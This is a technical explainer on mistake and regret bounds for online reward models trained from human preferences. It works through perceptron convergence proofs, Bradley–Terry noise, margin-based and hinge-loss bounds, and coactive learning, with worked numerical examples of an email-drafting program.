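# How many corrections does an online reward model need? Mistake bounds, margins and deep networks

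## What is counted: mistakes, updates, queries and regret

A reward model is a function, learned from human feedback, that scores each output of a system by how much a person would like it. Developers of language models use these scores to train their models to give answers that people prefer. Usually they collect a large batch of human judgements first and fit the reward model to it. In online learning, the reward model is in use from the first day, and people's reactions correct it as it goes. The theory of online learning studies how many corrections the model needs before it stops making mistakes. This theory grew out of convergence proofs from the early 1960s for the perceptron, a simple learning algorithm. In several cases it gives a definite number, which depends heavily on what one counts.

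### One round

A shopkeeper answers customers' emails with the help of a program. For each email, the program writes two draft replies, scores both with its reward model, and puts the higher-scoring draft at the top of the screen. The shopkeeper may then say which draft she prefers, and the program may change the reward model's parameters in response. Each email begins a new round, which consists of an input (the email), a choice (the draft on top), any feedback (her preference) and any change to the parameters. The algorithm that makes the choices and changes is called the learner, and the two drafts together with her preference form a comparison pair.

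This protocol does not require tomorrow's emails to resemble today's. Kanade motivates the set-up in *Mistake-Bounded Learning*, a lecture on computational learning theory, by noting that the source of the data may change over time. Theorists usually go further and let an adversary with full knowledge of the learner's rule pick each input, because a guarantee that holds against an adversary also holds for any real mailbox that meets the same assumptions.

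The feedback varies between versions of the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) study a learner that decides in each round whether to ask for a preference. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) treats a harsher case, in which the learner sees a correct output after each round but never learns whether its own output was good. The paper still scores the learner by a true reward that the learner cannot observe.

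### Four counts

A mistake is a round in which the learner's choice is wrong, or worse than the best available output by more than a stated tolerance. An update is a round in which the learner changes its parameters. A query is a round in which it asks the person for feedback. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best output: if r(x, y) is the true reward of output y for input x, and the learner chooses y₁, y₂, … for inputs x₁, x₂, …, then

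Regret after T rounds = Σ (best available reward for xₜ − r(xₜ, yₜ)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

An invented run of ten emails shows how much the counts can differ. The learner asks the shopkeeper whenever its scores for the two drafts differ by less than 1 point. It then updates if her answer contradicts its choice, or if her answer confirms its choice but the scores differ by less than half a point. The shopkeeper always answers according to her true reward, and the tolerance is zero.

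| Email | Learner's score lead for its choice | True reward of choice minus the other | Query | Update | Mistake | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.6 | yes | yes | yes | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | +0.5 | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | yes | yes | yes | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | +0.9 | yes | no | no | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | −1.0 | no | no | yes | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | +0.3 | yes | yes | no | 0 |
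| 7 | 1.2 | +0.8 | no | no | no | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | −0.1 | yes | yes | yes | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1.6 | +1.1 | no | no | no | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | +0.4 | yes | no | no | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **5** | **4** | **1.9** |

With a tolerance of 0.25, the number of mistakes falls from four to two, and the other totals do not change. Email 5 accounts for more than half of the regret, but the learner was confident and did not ask about it, so it got no correction. A log of the shopkeeper's answers would therefore show only three of the original four mistakes.

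Which count matters depends on who is affected. Queries take human time. Ji and colleagues mention about 62,000 comparisons used to fine-tune a single chat model, and they treat the query count and regret as separate measures of performance. Customers bear the regret. Updates matter mostly for the proofs, because for many classical algorithms they coincide with mistakes. Grove, Littlestone and Schuurmans (2001), in *General Convergence Results for Linear Discriminant Updates*, analyse a family of algorithms that change their weights if and only if they make a mistake.

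That restriction does not worsen the worst-case mistake bound. Kanade calls a learner conservative if it changes its rule only after a mistake, and shows that any learner that makes at most B mistakes has a conservative version with the same bound. The conservative version runs the original learner but feeds it only the rounds in which it made a mistake. The original learner, run on those rounds alone, makes a mistake in each of them, so there can be at most B. The argument requires feedback in every round, which the shopkeeper's program does not get.

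### Separable, realizable, margin, reward gap

A mistake bound limits the total number of mistakes a learner can make, "no matter how long the sequence" (Kakade, *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*). No learner has such a bound without assumptions, because an adversary that can assign any label can mark every choice wrong.

The usual assumption about the labels is that they are separable, meaning that some reward function of the assumed form agrees with all of them. Realizability is the assumption that the true reward, or the true law of preference, is in the learner's class of candidates. The two often hold together, but either can hold without the other. If a shopkeeper's taste is in the class but they sometimes click the wrong draft, the problem is realizable but the labels are not separable. Ten labels from someone whose taste is far outside the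 class may be separable by luck. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower definition, common in learning theory, which calls a problem realizable if the class contains rules with error arbitrarily close to zero, and so rules out wrong clicks.

Separability alone is too weak, so we also need a margin. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features. Subtract the features of the rejected draft from those of the preferred draft to get the difference vector z. A weight vector w ranks the pair correctly when w·z is positive. The margin γ is the smallest value of w·z over all pairs, where w is a correct weight vector of length 1. Kakade notes that multiplying w by any positive number leaves every decision unchanged, but it also rescales the margin, so the length must be fixed. For an endless sequence of pairs, "smallest" means the greatest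 lower bound, as in Grove and colleagues' definition. A correct w can then rank every pair correctly and still have a margin of zero, if w·z gets arbitrarily close to zero.

The reward gap Δ is the smallest difference in true reward between the best output for an input and any worse one. Ji and colleagues assume that it is positive. It does not measure differences among the worse outputs. If three drafts have true rewards 5, 2 and 1.9, the reward gap is 3, but if a learner also has to rank the two worse drafts, the margin is at most 0.1 (with weights of length 1).

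The reward gap also relates regret to the number of mistakes. With zero tolerance, each mistake adds at least Δ to regret and at most R, the largest difference in reward. Regret therefore lies between Δ times the number of mistakes and R times that number. In the ten emails, the true differences run from 0.1 to 1.1, so four mistakes could have added from 0.4 to 4.4 to regret.

### Why real preferences contradict themselves

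People asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer. The standard model of this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. For two outputs A and B to the same input it sets

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 99.3% if it is higher by 5. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities.

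No finite lead brings the probability to 1, so in the long run the labels will not be separable. Suppose A leads B by 2 and the shopkeeper compares them repeatedly, each time independently. The chance that she picks A every time is 0.88 to the power of the number of comparisons, which is about 8% after twenty and about 0.2% after fifty. A fixed ranking has to put either A or B on top, and a label will eventually contradict either order. The same holds for a stream of different pairs, as long as the differences in reward stay below some ceiling.

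Under Bradley–Terry labels, even the true reward function disagrees with the person in a steady fraction of rounds, here 12%, so the number of disagreements grows without limit. To get a finite count, one has to measure mistakes against the true reward, and even then the count may not be finite. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) describes a set-up with bounded random noise and a suitably changed measure of mistakes, in which the expected number still grows, though only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

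The model can also be false. Fang and colleagues point out that if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their preferences. The problem is then not realizable for any reward model that assigns scores.

### A threshold on a line

The simplest example in which the margin is decisive has one unknown number, a threshold θ. Each email has a severity x between 0 and 1, from mild query to furious complaint, and the program chooses between a plain reply and one with an apology. The shopkeeper wants the apology exactly when x is at least θ, and she never misclicks. The reward for the apology is x − θ higher than the reward for the plain reply.

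An adversary can still force mistakes without end. It first sends an email of severity 1/2 and declares the program wrong whether or not it apologises. This places θ above 1/2 if the program apologised, and at or below 1/2 if it did not. Either way, half of the interval remains, and the adversary sends the next email with a severity at its midpoint. After ten emails the program has made ten mistakes and the remaining interval is about a thousandth wide. After twenty it is about a millionth wide, but it still has a midpoint, so the adversary can continue. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) lays out these questions as a binary tree of infinite depth; the depth of the largest such tree is called the Littlestone dimension. For a single θ to fit the endless sequence, the adversary should also trim a little from the end of the interval next to its last question, so that the intervals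 close in on a point that no earlier answer has excluded.

Every answer here was truthful for some θ, and every finite stretch of the sequence is separable. The adversary exploited the freedom to choose queries ever closer to the boundary.

If every severity must lie at least γ away from θ, the number of mistakes can be bounded. The program keeps the interval of thresholds still possible, apologises when x is at or above the midpoint, and shrinks the interval only after a mistake. A mistake at x means that x lies between the midpoint and θ, so the program can discard the half of the interval that doesn't contain θ. It also means that the midpoint is at least γ from θ, which is possible only while the interval is at least 2γ wide. The interval starts at width 1 and at least halves with each mistake, so the program makes at most log₂(1/γ) mistakes. That is at most six for γ = 0.01 and nineteen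 for γ = 0.000001. In one dimension, the bound therefore grows slowly as γ shrinks. With many features the standard bounds are worse, and the perceptron's grows as 1/γ².

The adversary's choice of inputs matters as much as the missing margin. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) uses thresholds to illustrate how differently the same class behaves when inputs are independent random draws. In that case, Bousquet and colleagues give an error rate that falls in proportion to 1/n after n examples. Summed over rounds, this rate gives an expected number of mistakes that grows at most logarithmically with the number of emails, even without a margin.

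### What "stabilises" can mean

People who say that a reward model stabilises may mean any of three things, none of which guarantees the others: it makes no further mistakes, its parameters stop moving, or it has found the true reward.

*Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) uses the word to mean that mistakes end, which is the sense relevant to a mistake bound. The parameters may still keep moving. If the labels are separable, doubling all the weights leaves every ranking unchanged and makes every observed label more probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, so a program that maximises this probability never reaches a best finite setting. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that under plain gradient descent only the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin, and does so very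 slowly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the leading term of the weights as a fixed vector times log t, where t is training time. By that formula the weights are about a third longer at step 10,000 than at step 1,000, even though the last misranked pair may have come much earlier. Similarly, when each item has its own score, the estimate for an item that wins all its comparisons grows without limit. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result of Ford's that rules this out when, however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

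Parameters can also stop changing while mistakes continue. The program in the table would repeat its mistake on email 5 with every similar email as long as its confidence stayed high and it made no query.

Finding the true reward is a stronger requirement still. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons even with unlimited data. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the outputs. Suppose three drafts have true rewards 3, 2 and 0, and a reward model scores them 3, 0.1 and 0. Both rank the drafts the same way, so a perfectly consistent shopkeeper's choices can't distinguish them. Her choices can if they vary according to Bradley–Terry, because she then picks the first draft over the second 73% of the time under the true rewards and 95%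 of the time under the model's scores. Noise of this form therefore gives information about how far apart the rewards are, although Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on infinite data.

A program that only has to put the best draft on top needs only the correct order. A program that must choose between a certain middling outcome and a coin flip between the best and the worst also needs to know how far apart the rewards are. Here, the certain outcome is better under the true rewards, at 2 against an expected 1.5 for the coin flip, but worse under the model's scores, at 0.1 against 1.5.

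Even when only mistakes are counted, a finite bound limits how many occur but not when. Suppose the threshold program has γ = 0.01, so that it errs at most six times, and θ is 0.2. For ten years, all emails have severity 0.05 or 0.95, and the program, with its midpoint starting at 0.5, handles every one correctly. In the eleventh year an email of severity 0.4 arrives, and the program makes its first mistake. The bound of six was true throughout, but no one could tell from the ten years without a mistake how many of the six were still to come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* entry makes the same point about scientific inquiry, using William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when a method has settled on the right answer.

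If the emails are independent draws from one unchanging source, a weaker guarantee is available. Kanade shows that a conservative learner with mistake bound B can stop after (1/ε)·ln(B/δ) consecutive rounds without a mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, its current rule will then err on less than a fraction ε of future inputs. For B = 6, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, that is about 480 emails in a row, and the shopkeeper must check each one.

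## The perceptron on comparison pairs

The oldest mistake bound applies when the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features. Let φ(x, y) be the features of output y for input x, and let w be the learner's weights, so that the learner's score is w·φ(x, y). For a comparison pair with difference vector z, the preferred draft then leads by w·z. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, starts with w = 0 and applies one rule to every pair:

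If w·z ≤ 0, replace w with w + z. Otherwise leave w unchanged.

The learner therefore updates when it misorders the two drafts or their scores tie. At zero weights every pair ties, so a learner that ignored ties would never make a first update. Each update raises the preferred draft's score relative to the other draft's by |z|², the squared length of z. The preferred draft may still not score higher, and as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, the update can also introduce errors on other examples.

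Textbooks usually present the perceptron as a classifier with labels +1 and −1. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, also gives the form needed here. Given a list of vectors, the perceptron looks for weights whose inner product with each vector is positive, and it repeatedly adds any vector that violates this condition to the weights. Difference vectors form such a list, so the classical theorems apply. The learner doesn't need an intercept, because a constant added to every reward cancels in the subtraction.

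### Novikoff's proof

Orabona considers Albert Novikoff's convergence proof the cleanest of those from the early 1960s. It assumes that every difference vector z has length at most R, and that some weight vector u of length 1 satisfies u·z ≥ γ > 0 for every pair. The learner doesn't need u, R or γ as inputs.

Suppose the learner has made M updates. Each one added some z to w, and u·z is at least γ, so u·w has grown by at least γ each time. Starting from zero, this gives the first inequality:

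u·w ≥ Mγ.

The second inequality limits the length of w. When the learner adds z,

|w + z|² = |w|² + 2w·z + |z|² ≤ |w|² + R²,

because w·z ≤ 0 whenever the learner updates. After M updates, |w|² ≤ MR², so |w| ≤ R√M.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Since u has length 1, u·w ≤ |w|, and therefore

Mγ ≤ u·w ≤ |w| ≤ R√M.

Dividing by γ√M gives √M ≤ R/γ, so M ≤ (R/γ)².

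The weights' component in the right direction grows at least in proportion to M, while their length grows at most in proportion to the square root of M. Grove and colleagues call the quantity used in this kind of argument a measure of progress. For the perceptron it is |w| − u·w, which can never be negative. Too many updates would make it negative, so the number of updates is limited. They show that the same kind of argument covers Winnow, a family of algorithms that multiply weights instead of adding to them.

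If the features of each single output have length at most 1, a difference vector has length at most 2, and the bound becomes 4/γ². That is 400 updates for γ = 0.1 and 40,000 for γ = 0.01. A difference vector reaches length 2 only if the two outputs have exactly opposite features. If the features of the two outputs are always at right angles, |z|² is at most 2 and the bound halves. This happens in the multiclass perceptron, where the program chooses among a fixed set of standard replies and keeps separate weights for each. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues, 2026) quotes the corresponding bound from earlier work as 2R²/γ², where R is the length of the input's features.

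### Seventeen updates by hand

Suppose the shopkeeper's drafts have two features, friendliness and precision. In one pair she prefers the friendlier draft, and the difference vector is (1, 0). In another she prefers a draft that is slightly more precise but less friendly, and the difference vector is (−0.3, 0.1). Weights that rank both pairs correctly must be positive on friendliness and more than three times as large on precision. The learner sees the two pairs alternately, starting with the first. These are the rounds in which it updates:

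| Update | Round | Difference vector | w·z before | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.3 | (0.7, 0.1) |
| 3 | 4 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.2 | (0.4, 0.2) |
| 4 | 6 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.1 | (0.1, 0.3) |
| 5 | 8 | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0 | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| 6 | 9 | (1, 0) | −0.2 | (0.8, 0.4) |
| 7 | 10 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 8 | 12 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.1 | (0.2, 0.6) |
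| 9 | 14 | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0 | (−0.1, 0.7) |
| 10 | 15 | (1, 0) | −0.1 | (0.9, 0.7) |
| 11 | 16 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.2 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 12 | 18 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.1 | (0.3, 0.9) |
| 13 | 20 | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 14 | 21 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 15 | 22 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.2 | (0.7, 1.1) |
| 16 | 24 | (−0.3, 0.1) | −0.1 | (0.4, 1.2) |
| 17 | 26 | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0 | (0.1, 1.3) |

At (0.1, 1.3) the preferred draft leads by 0.1 in both pairs, and the learner never updates again. (These are exact fractions. A computer's rounding may break the ties differently.)

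The longest difference vector has length 1. The unit vector with the largest margin is (1, 13)/√170, which gives both pairs a margin of 1/√170, or about 0.077. Novikoff's bound is therefore 170, ten times the actual count. The final weights happen to point in the direction of the best u, so the first inequality and Cauchy–Schwarz hold with equality, and all the slack comes from the second inequality. That inequality would allow |w|² to reach 17, but |w|² reached only 1.7. This is partly because the second difference vector is short, with a squared length of 0.1, and partly because adding z to weights that misorder the pair raises |w|² by less than |z|². Mohri and Rostamizadeh's *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* keeps the actual lengths in the proof. It replaces R²M with the sum of |z|² over the updates, which is known only after the run. Here the sum is 4 × 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 5.3, which gives M ≤ 30.

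Dividing each difference vector by its own length doesn't change which draft should win, and it can never worsen the bound. In this example, it lowers the bound from 170 to 38 and the number of updates from seventeen to two.

### What the assumptions do

Without a margin, u·w need not grow by any fixed amount with each mistake, so the first inequality gives no useful bound. No other learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes either, as the example of a threshold on a line showed, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) states the same for linear classifiers in general.

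The limit R on length matters too. Consider the difference vectors (1, 1), (1, −2), (1, 4), (1, −8) and so on, where the second entry doubles and changes sign each time. The weights (1, 0) rank all of these pairs correctly with a margin of 1. But the perceptron ties on the first pair and misorders every later one, because each update is large enough to give the second weight the sign of the latest second entry, which is the wrong sign for the next pair.

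Because the weights start at zero, there is no need to choose a step size. If the learner added 5z instead of z, all weights would be five times larger and every decision would be the same. Orabona uses this in his proof by picking the best step size after the fact. The theorem also assumes nothing about the order of the pairs, their source or the number of features.

The remaining assumption is separability, which real preferences eventually violate. Suppose the shopkeeper prefers A to B on odd days and B to A on even days, so that the learner sees z, −z, z, −z. The learner ties on z and moves from w = 0 to w = z, then misorders −z and moves back to 0. This cycle repeats forever, with an update in every round. No u can have a positive inner product with both z and −z, so Novikoff's theorem doesn't apply.

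### Bounds for contradictory labels

For such data, one can still compare the learner with the best fixed weights. Choose any u of length at most 1 and any target margin ρ > 0, and charge u the hinge loss on each pair:

ℓ = max(0, 1 − u·z/ρ).

The loss is zero if u ranks the pair correctly with a margin of at least ρ, between 0 and 1 if it ranks the pair correctly but too narrowly, and more than 1 if it ranks the pair wrongly. Let L be the sum of these losses over the rounds in which the perceptron updates. Mohri and Rostamizadeh show that

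M ≤ (R/ρ + √L)².

Only the first inequality of Novikoff's proof changes. The definition of the loss implies u·z ≥ ρ(1 − ℓ), so after M updates u·w ≥ ρ(M − L). The length of w is still at most R√M, so M ≤ L + (R/ρ)√M. Solving this quadratic inequality for √M gives the result.

A second bound, which goes back to Freund and Schapire (1999), replaces √L with the square root of the sum of squared losses. The proof adds one feature per round, which is zero in all other rounds and so doesn't affect the learner's later choices. Extending the comparison weights to these features can correct the pairs those weights got wrong. The data become separable, with longer vectors and a smaller margin, so Novikoff's argument applies.

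Which bound is better depends on the losses. The table uses R = 2 and ρ = 0.1 and assumes that the listed losses are the only nonzero ones.

| Pairs with a loss | Bound from the losses | Bound from the squared losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
| 1,000 pairs ranked correctly with a margin of 0.09 (loss 0.1 each) | 900 | 536 |
| 100 wrong clicks, each against a true lead of 0.1 (loss 2 each) | 1,165 | 1,600 |

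The squared version tends to give a tighter bound when there are many near misses, while the plain one tends to be tighter when there are a few bad contradictions. Both bounds hold for every u and ρ, so we can use the smallest value over all choices.

Neither is a mistake bound in the full sense, because the losses keep growing if the contradictions continue. With wrong clicks of this kind in 1% of rounds, L grows by 0.02 per round, and in the long run the bound allows updates in about 2% of rounds. In the extreme case of the alternating shopkeeper, the best u is zero, with a loss of 1 in every round. For large ρ the bound then approaches the number of rounds, and the learner does update in every round. These counts also include some updates made when the program was right and the click was wrong.

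Orabona describes the Gaptron, a randomised algorithm related to the perceptron, which shows a random draft with some probability when its scores are close. With a suitable loss, its expected number of mistakes is at most the sum of squared hinge losses over all rounds plus 2(R/ρ)². This bound is lower than the perceptron's for the 100 wrong clicks (1,200 instead of 1,600) but higher for the 1,000 near misses (810 instead of 536).

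### Can another learner do better?

With enough features, no deterministic learner can improve on Novikoff's bound. Kakade's *Perceptron Lower Bound & The Winnow Algorithm* proves this with a short construction. In the version for comparison pairs, the two drafts in each round differ in one feature that has never differed before, so earlier answers don't help the learner choose. An adversary waits for the learner's choice and declares the other draft better. After n rounds, the adversary needs some u of length at most 1 that agrees with all n answers, and it can build one by giving each feature a weight of γ or −γ. If the difference vectors have length 1, each pair then has a margin of γ, and u has length γ√n, which is at most 1 as long as n ≤ 1/γ². If they have length 2, half that weight per feature gives the same margin, and the adversary can continue until n = 4/γ². In this second case,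 with γ = 0.1 and at least 400 features, it can force 400 mistakes, which equals the perceptron's bound.

Other learners can do better than the perceptron when there are few features. *Margin-Independent Online Multiclass Learning via Convex Geometry* (2021) gives an algorithm whose number of mistakes grows only as d log(1/γ) + d log d, where d is the number of features. An older bound by Kakade, for a majority vote over a fine grid of candidate weights, guarantees at most 13 mistakes in the two-feature example above, compared with 170 for the perceptron. For γ = 0.1 and difference vectors of length up to 2, Kakade's bound is lower than the perceptron's 400 only up to about 34 features. Kakade also calls running the vote extremely inefficient.

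Kakade's adversary also relies on a reward that spreads its weight evenly over all features. If only a few features matter, Winnow can be far better. It keeps positive weights that sum to 1 and, after a mistake, multiplies each by an exponential factor set by the corresponding entry of z. For example, a shopkeeper might compare drafts with 4,096 features, whose differences lie between −1 and 1, but care about only one feature, which always differs by 1 in favour of the draft she prefers. With that reward as u, the perceptron's bound is 4,096 mistakes. Kakade's bound for Winnow is 2 ln 4,096, which allows at most 16 mistakes, if its step size is tuned to the margin.

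*Efficient Online Large-Margin Classification via Dual Certificates* (Ho-Nguyen, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that makes at most two mistakes when the positive examples form one tight cluster and the negative examples form another, far away. On such data, an adversary can force the perceptron to make arbitrarily many mistakes, because R measures distance from the origin and both clusters can lie far from it. Comparison pairs avoid the most obvious version of this problem, since a vector added to the features of every output cancels in the subtraction. The differences could still share an offset if, for example, one of the two drafts always came from a much wordier program.

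*Linear Separation via Optimism* (2020) claims a method whose number of updates is proportional to only 1/γ. This result doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the method uses a whole stored data set for each update, while Kakade's adversary forces mistakes on pairs that have not yet arrived.

### Updating on narrow wins

The plain perceptron stops updating once every preferred draft scores higher than the rejected one, even if only slightly. Rachkovskij and colleagues note that its final boundary can lie arbitrarily close to an example. A tiny change in a draft's features could then reverse the ranking.

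A common remedy is to update whenever w·z is less than some threshold β, even if the order is already right. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* uses β = 1 and shows that this rule is gradient descent on a hinge loss, one example at a time. In the proof, 2w·z can now be as large as 2β at an update, so the squared length of w grows by up to R² + 2β and the bound becomes

M ≤ (R² + 2β)/γ².

For R = 2, γ = 0.1 and β = 1, the bound is 600 instead of 400. But if the learner cycles through a finite set of pairs until it stops updating, every pair in the set has w·z ≥ β. Dividing by the largest possible length of w shows that the margin is at least γβ/(R² + 2β). This lower bound is a sixth of the best possible margin for these numbers, and it approaches half as β grows.

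On the two pairs from the hand-worked run, the rule with β = 1 makes 170 updates and ends at (1, 13). In 50 of those rounds the learner had the order wrong or tied, compared with 17 for the plain perceptron. The threshold brought no benefit here because the plain perceptron had already found the best direction by luck. The threshold was large relative to the second difference vector, and the learner kept strengthening the weight on friendliness when the first pair's lead was positive but below 1, which undid the correction to the second pair. Rachkovskij and colleagues point out that more mistakes need not mean slower convergence overall. In their experiments, a variant that requires a lead equal to a fixed fraction of the correct class's own score usually classified more accurately than the standard perceptron. That requirement is awkward for a reward model, because adding a constant to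 all scores should make no difference but would change the required lead.

When pairs are drawn independently from one source, the small-margin rule also has a guarantee for new pairs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows that if the learner cycles through n pairs until it stops updating, the chance that a new pair has w·z < 1 is at most the expected mistake bound divided by n + 1. With a mistake bound of 600, it takes about 60,000 pairs to guarantee a chance of at most 1%.

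### Features from a frozen network

The argument so far allows any features, including the output of a neural network. A developer can take a pre-trained language model, keep its parameters fixed, and use its internal activations for each draft as φ(x, y). The shopkeeper's corrections then change only the final weights w. Novikoff's proof applies unchanged, however deep the network is and however many activations it has, because φ stays the same from round to round.

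But the margin has to hold in those activations. If the network gives two drafts identical features, the difference vector is zero and no update to the weights can break the tie in their scores. Nearly identical features are almost as bad, since they force γ to be tiny. A network may well fail to separate drafts that differ in a way obvious to the shopkeeper, such as promising a 10% or a 100% refund, if its training never required it to.

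Rachkovskij and colleagues cite the success of linear classifiers on frozen networks as a sign that learned features often make classes approximately linearly separable. This is encouraging, but the evidence concerns class labels rather than preferences, and only the hinge-loss bounds apply when separability is approximate. A developer can compute the margin on past comparisons, but the next pair may have a smaller margin.

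Mohri and Rostamizadeh describe the kernel perceptron, which doesn't compute feature vectors explicitly and needs only a function K that returns the inner product of any two of them. For comparison pairs, the learner stores the preferred and rejected drafts from each update. To score a new draft, it computes the draft's K-value with the preferred draft minus its K-value with the rejected one for each stored pair, then sums these differences. The reward model is therefore a list of past corrections, and under Novikoff's assumptions the list never contains more than (R/γ)² pairs.

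This argument requires φ to stay fixed. If the corrections also train the network, the difference vector of an old pair changes after the learner has added it, and the sum in the first inequality no longer describes the current weights. The preference perceptron keeps φ fixed but accepts weaker feedback, since the output the person supplies need only be better than the learner's.

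## Corrections that improve the output without being the best

Suppose the shopkeeper's program now shows her a single draft, which she edits before sending. She fixes what bothers her most and leaves the rest, so her version is better than the draft but rarely the best possible reply. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) built a theory on this kind of feedback in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In each round of coactive learning, the program receives an input xₜ and shows an output yₜ. The person returns an output ȳₜ with a higher true reward if she can find one, but doesn't tell the program how much higher it is.

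Such feedback is often a by-product of ordinary use. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks on B and D, she would probably have preferred a list that starts with B and D. A customer who is offered one film and rents another also supplies an improvement. Each round gives the learner a pair of outputs to compare, but the user provides one of them. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) see this as an advantage, because the user leads the learner to better outputs that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

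### How helpful a correction must be

Let yₜ* be the best output for xₜ. A correction is strictly α-informative, for some α above 0 and at most 1, if

r(xₜ, ȳₜ) − r(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ α · (r(xₜ, yₜ*) − r(xₜ, yₜ)).

The person's correction recovers at least a fraction α of the reward gap between the program's output and the best one. If the best reply is worth 10, the draft 2 and the shopkeeper's version 4, she has recovered 2 of the 8 missing points, or a quarter. On another email she might raise a draft from 9 to 9.5 and recover half of the missing point. The same α must hold in every round, so for these two emails it is 0.25. The learner doesn't need to know α, which appears only in the analysis.

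Some edits make the output worse, so Shivaswamy and Joachims subtract a slack term ξₜ ≥ 0 from the right-hand side. If the shopkeeper turns a draft worth 8 into one worth 7, then with α = 0.25 her edit should have added 0.5 but instead removed 1, so the slack is 1.5. With enough slack, any feedback fits the definition. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), a longer version of the work, also lets the slack be negative, so that unusually good corrections can offset bad ones.

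A weaker condition requires the gain only on average over the ways the person might respond to a given draft. She can then make some harmful edits while the slack stays at zero. This condition is still hard to meet when the drafts are nearly perfect. If a draft is already the best reply, no edit can improve it, so if she sometimes makes it worse, her average gain is negative and the slack is positive again.

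### The preference perceptron

Assume that the true reward is w*·φ(x, y) for some unknown weights w*, and that the features of any single output have length at most R. A difference vector then has length at most 2R. (In the perceptron bounds above, R was the limit for the difference vector itself.) The preference perceptron starts with w = 0, shows the output with the highest score w·φ(xₜ, y), and after each response adds the difference vector

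zₜ = φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ).

If the person returns the output unchanged, zₜ is zero and the weights stay the same. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds

average regret ≤ 2R|w*| / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) · Σ ξₜ.

The proof uses the same two quantities as Novikoff's. The first is the length of w. The program showed yₜ because no output scored higher, so w·zₜ ≤ 0. As before, each update therefore adds at most |zₜ|² ≤ 4R² to |w|², so |w| is at most 2R√T after T rounds.

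Second, each update raises w*·w by w*·zₜ, which is exactly the true improvement r(xₜ, ȳₜ) − r(xₜ, yₜ). After T rounds, w*·w equals the sum of all improvements. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

sum of improvements = w*·w ≤ |w*||w| ≤ 2R|w*|√T.

By definition, each improvement is at least α times that round's regret, minus the slack ξₜ. So α times the total regret is at most 2R|w*|√T + Σ ξₜ, and dividing by αT gives the theorem.

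The bound doesn't involve a margin, because the proof adds up the actual improvements and doesn't need each one to reach a minimum size. With R = 1, |w*| = 1, α = 0.5 and no slack, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after 1,600 rounds. With α = 0.1, the same guarantee takes 40,000 rounds.

The first step requires only that the program scored its own output at least as high as the person's. This matters for language models because they can't score every possible text. Tucker and colleagues' method samples a few replies and shows the highest-scoring one. They note that the theorem still applies as long as the person's version scores lower than the reply shown.

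The learner also has to compute the features of whatever the person returns. If the shopkeeper adds a phone number and no feature registers phone numbers, zₜ doesn't reflect that edit. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) addresses this by letting people critique examples as well as improve them, so the learner can acquire features it lacked.

### A count of corrections

Shivaswamy and Joachims contrast their regret bound with the standard perceptron's mistake bound. The inequalities behind their regret bound also give a finite limit on the number of corrections if we also assume that the learner changes its weights only when the person corrects it and that every correction raises the true reward by at least ε > 0. We derived this limit from their proof, and it is not part of their theorem.

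After M corrections, the sum of improvements is at least Mε. The length of w is at most 2R√M, because rounds without a correction leave w unchanged. Therefore

Mε ≤ w*·w ≤ 2R|w*|√M,

and so

M ≤ 4R²|w*|²/ε².

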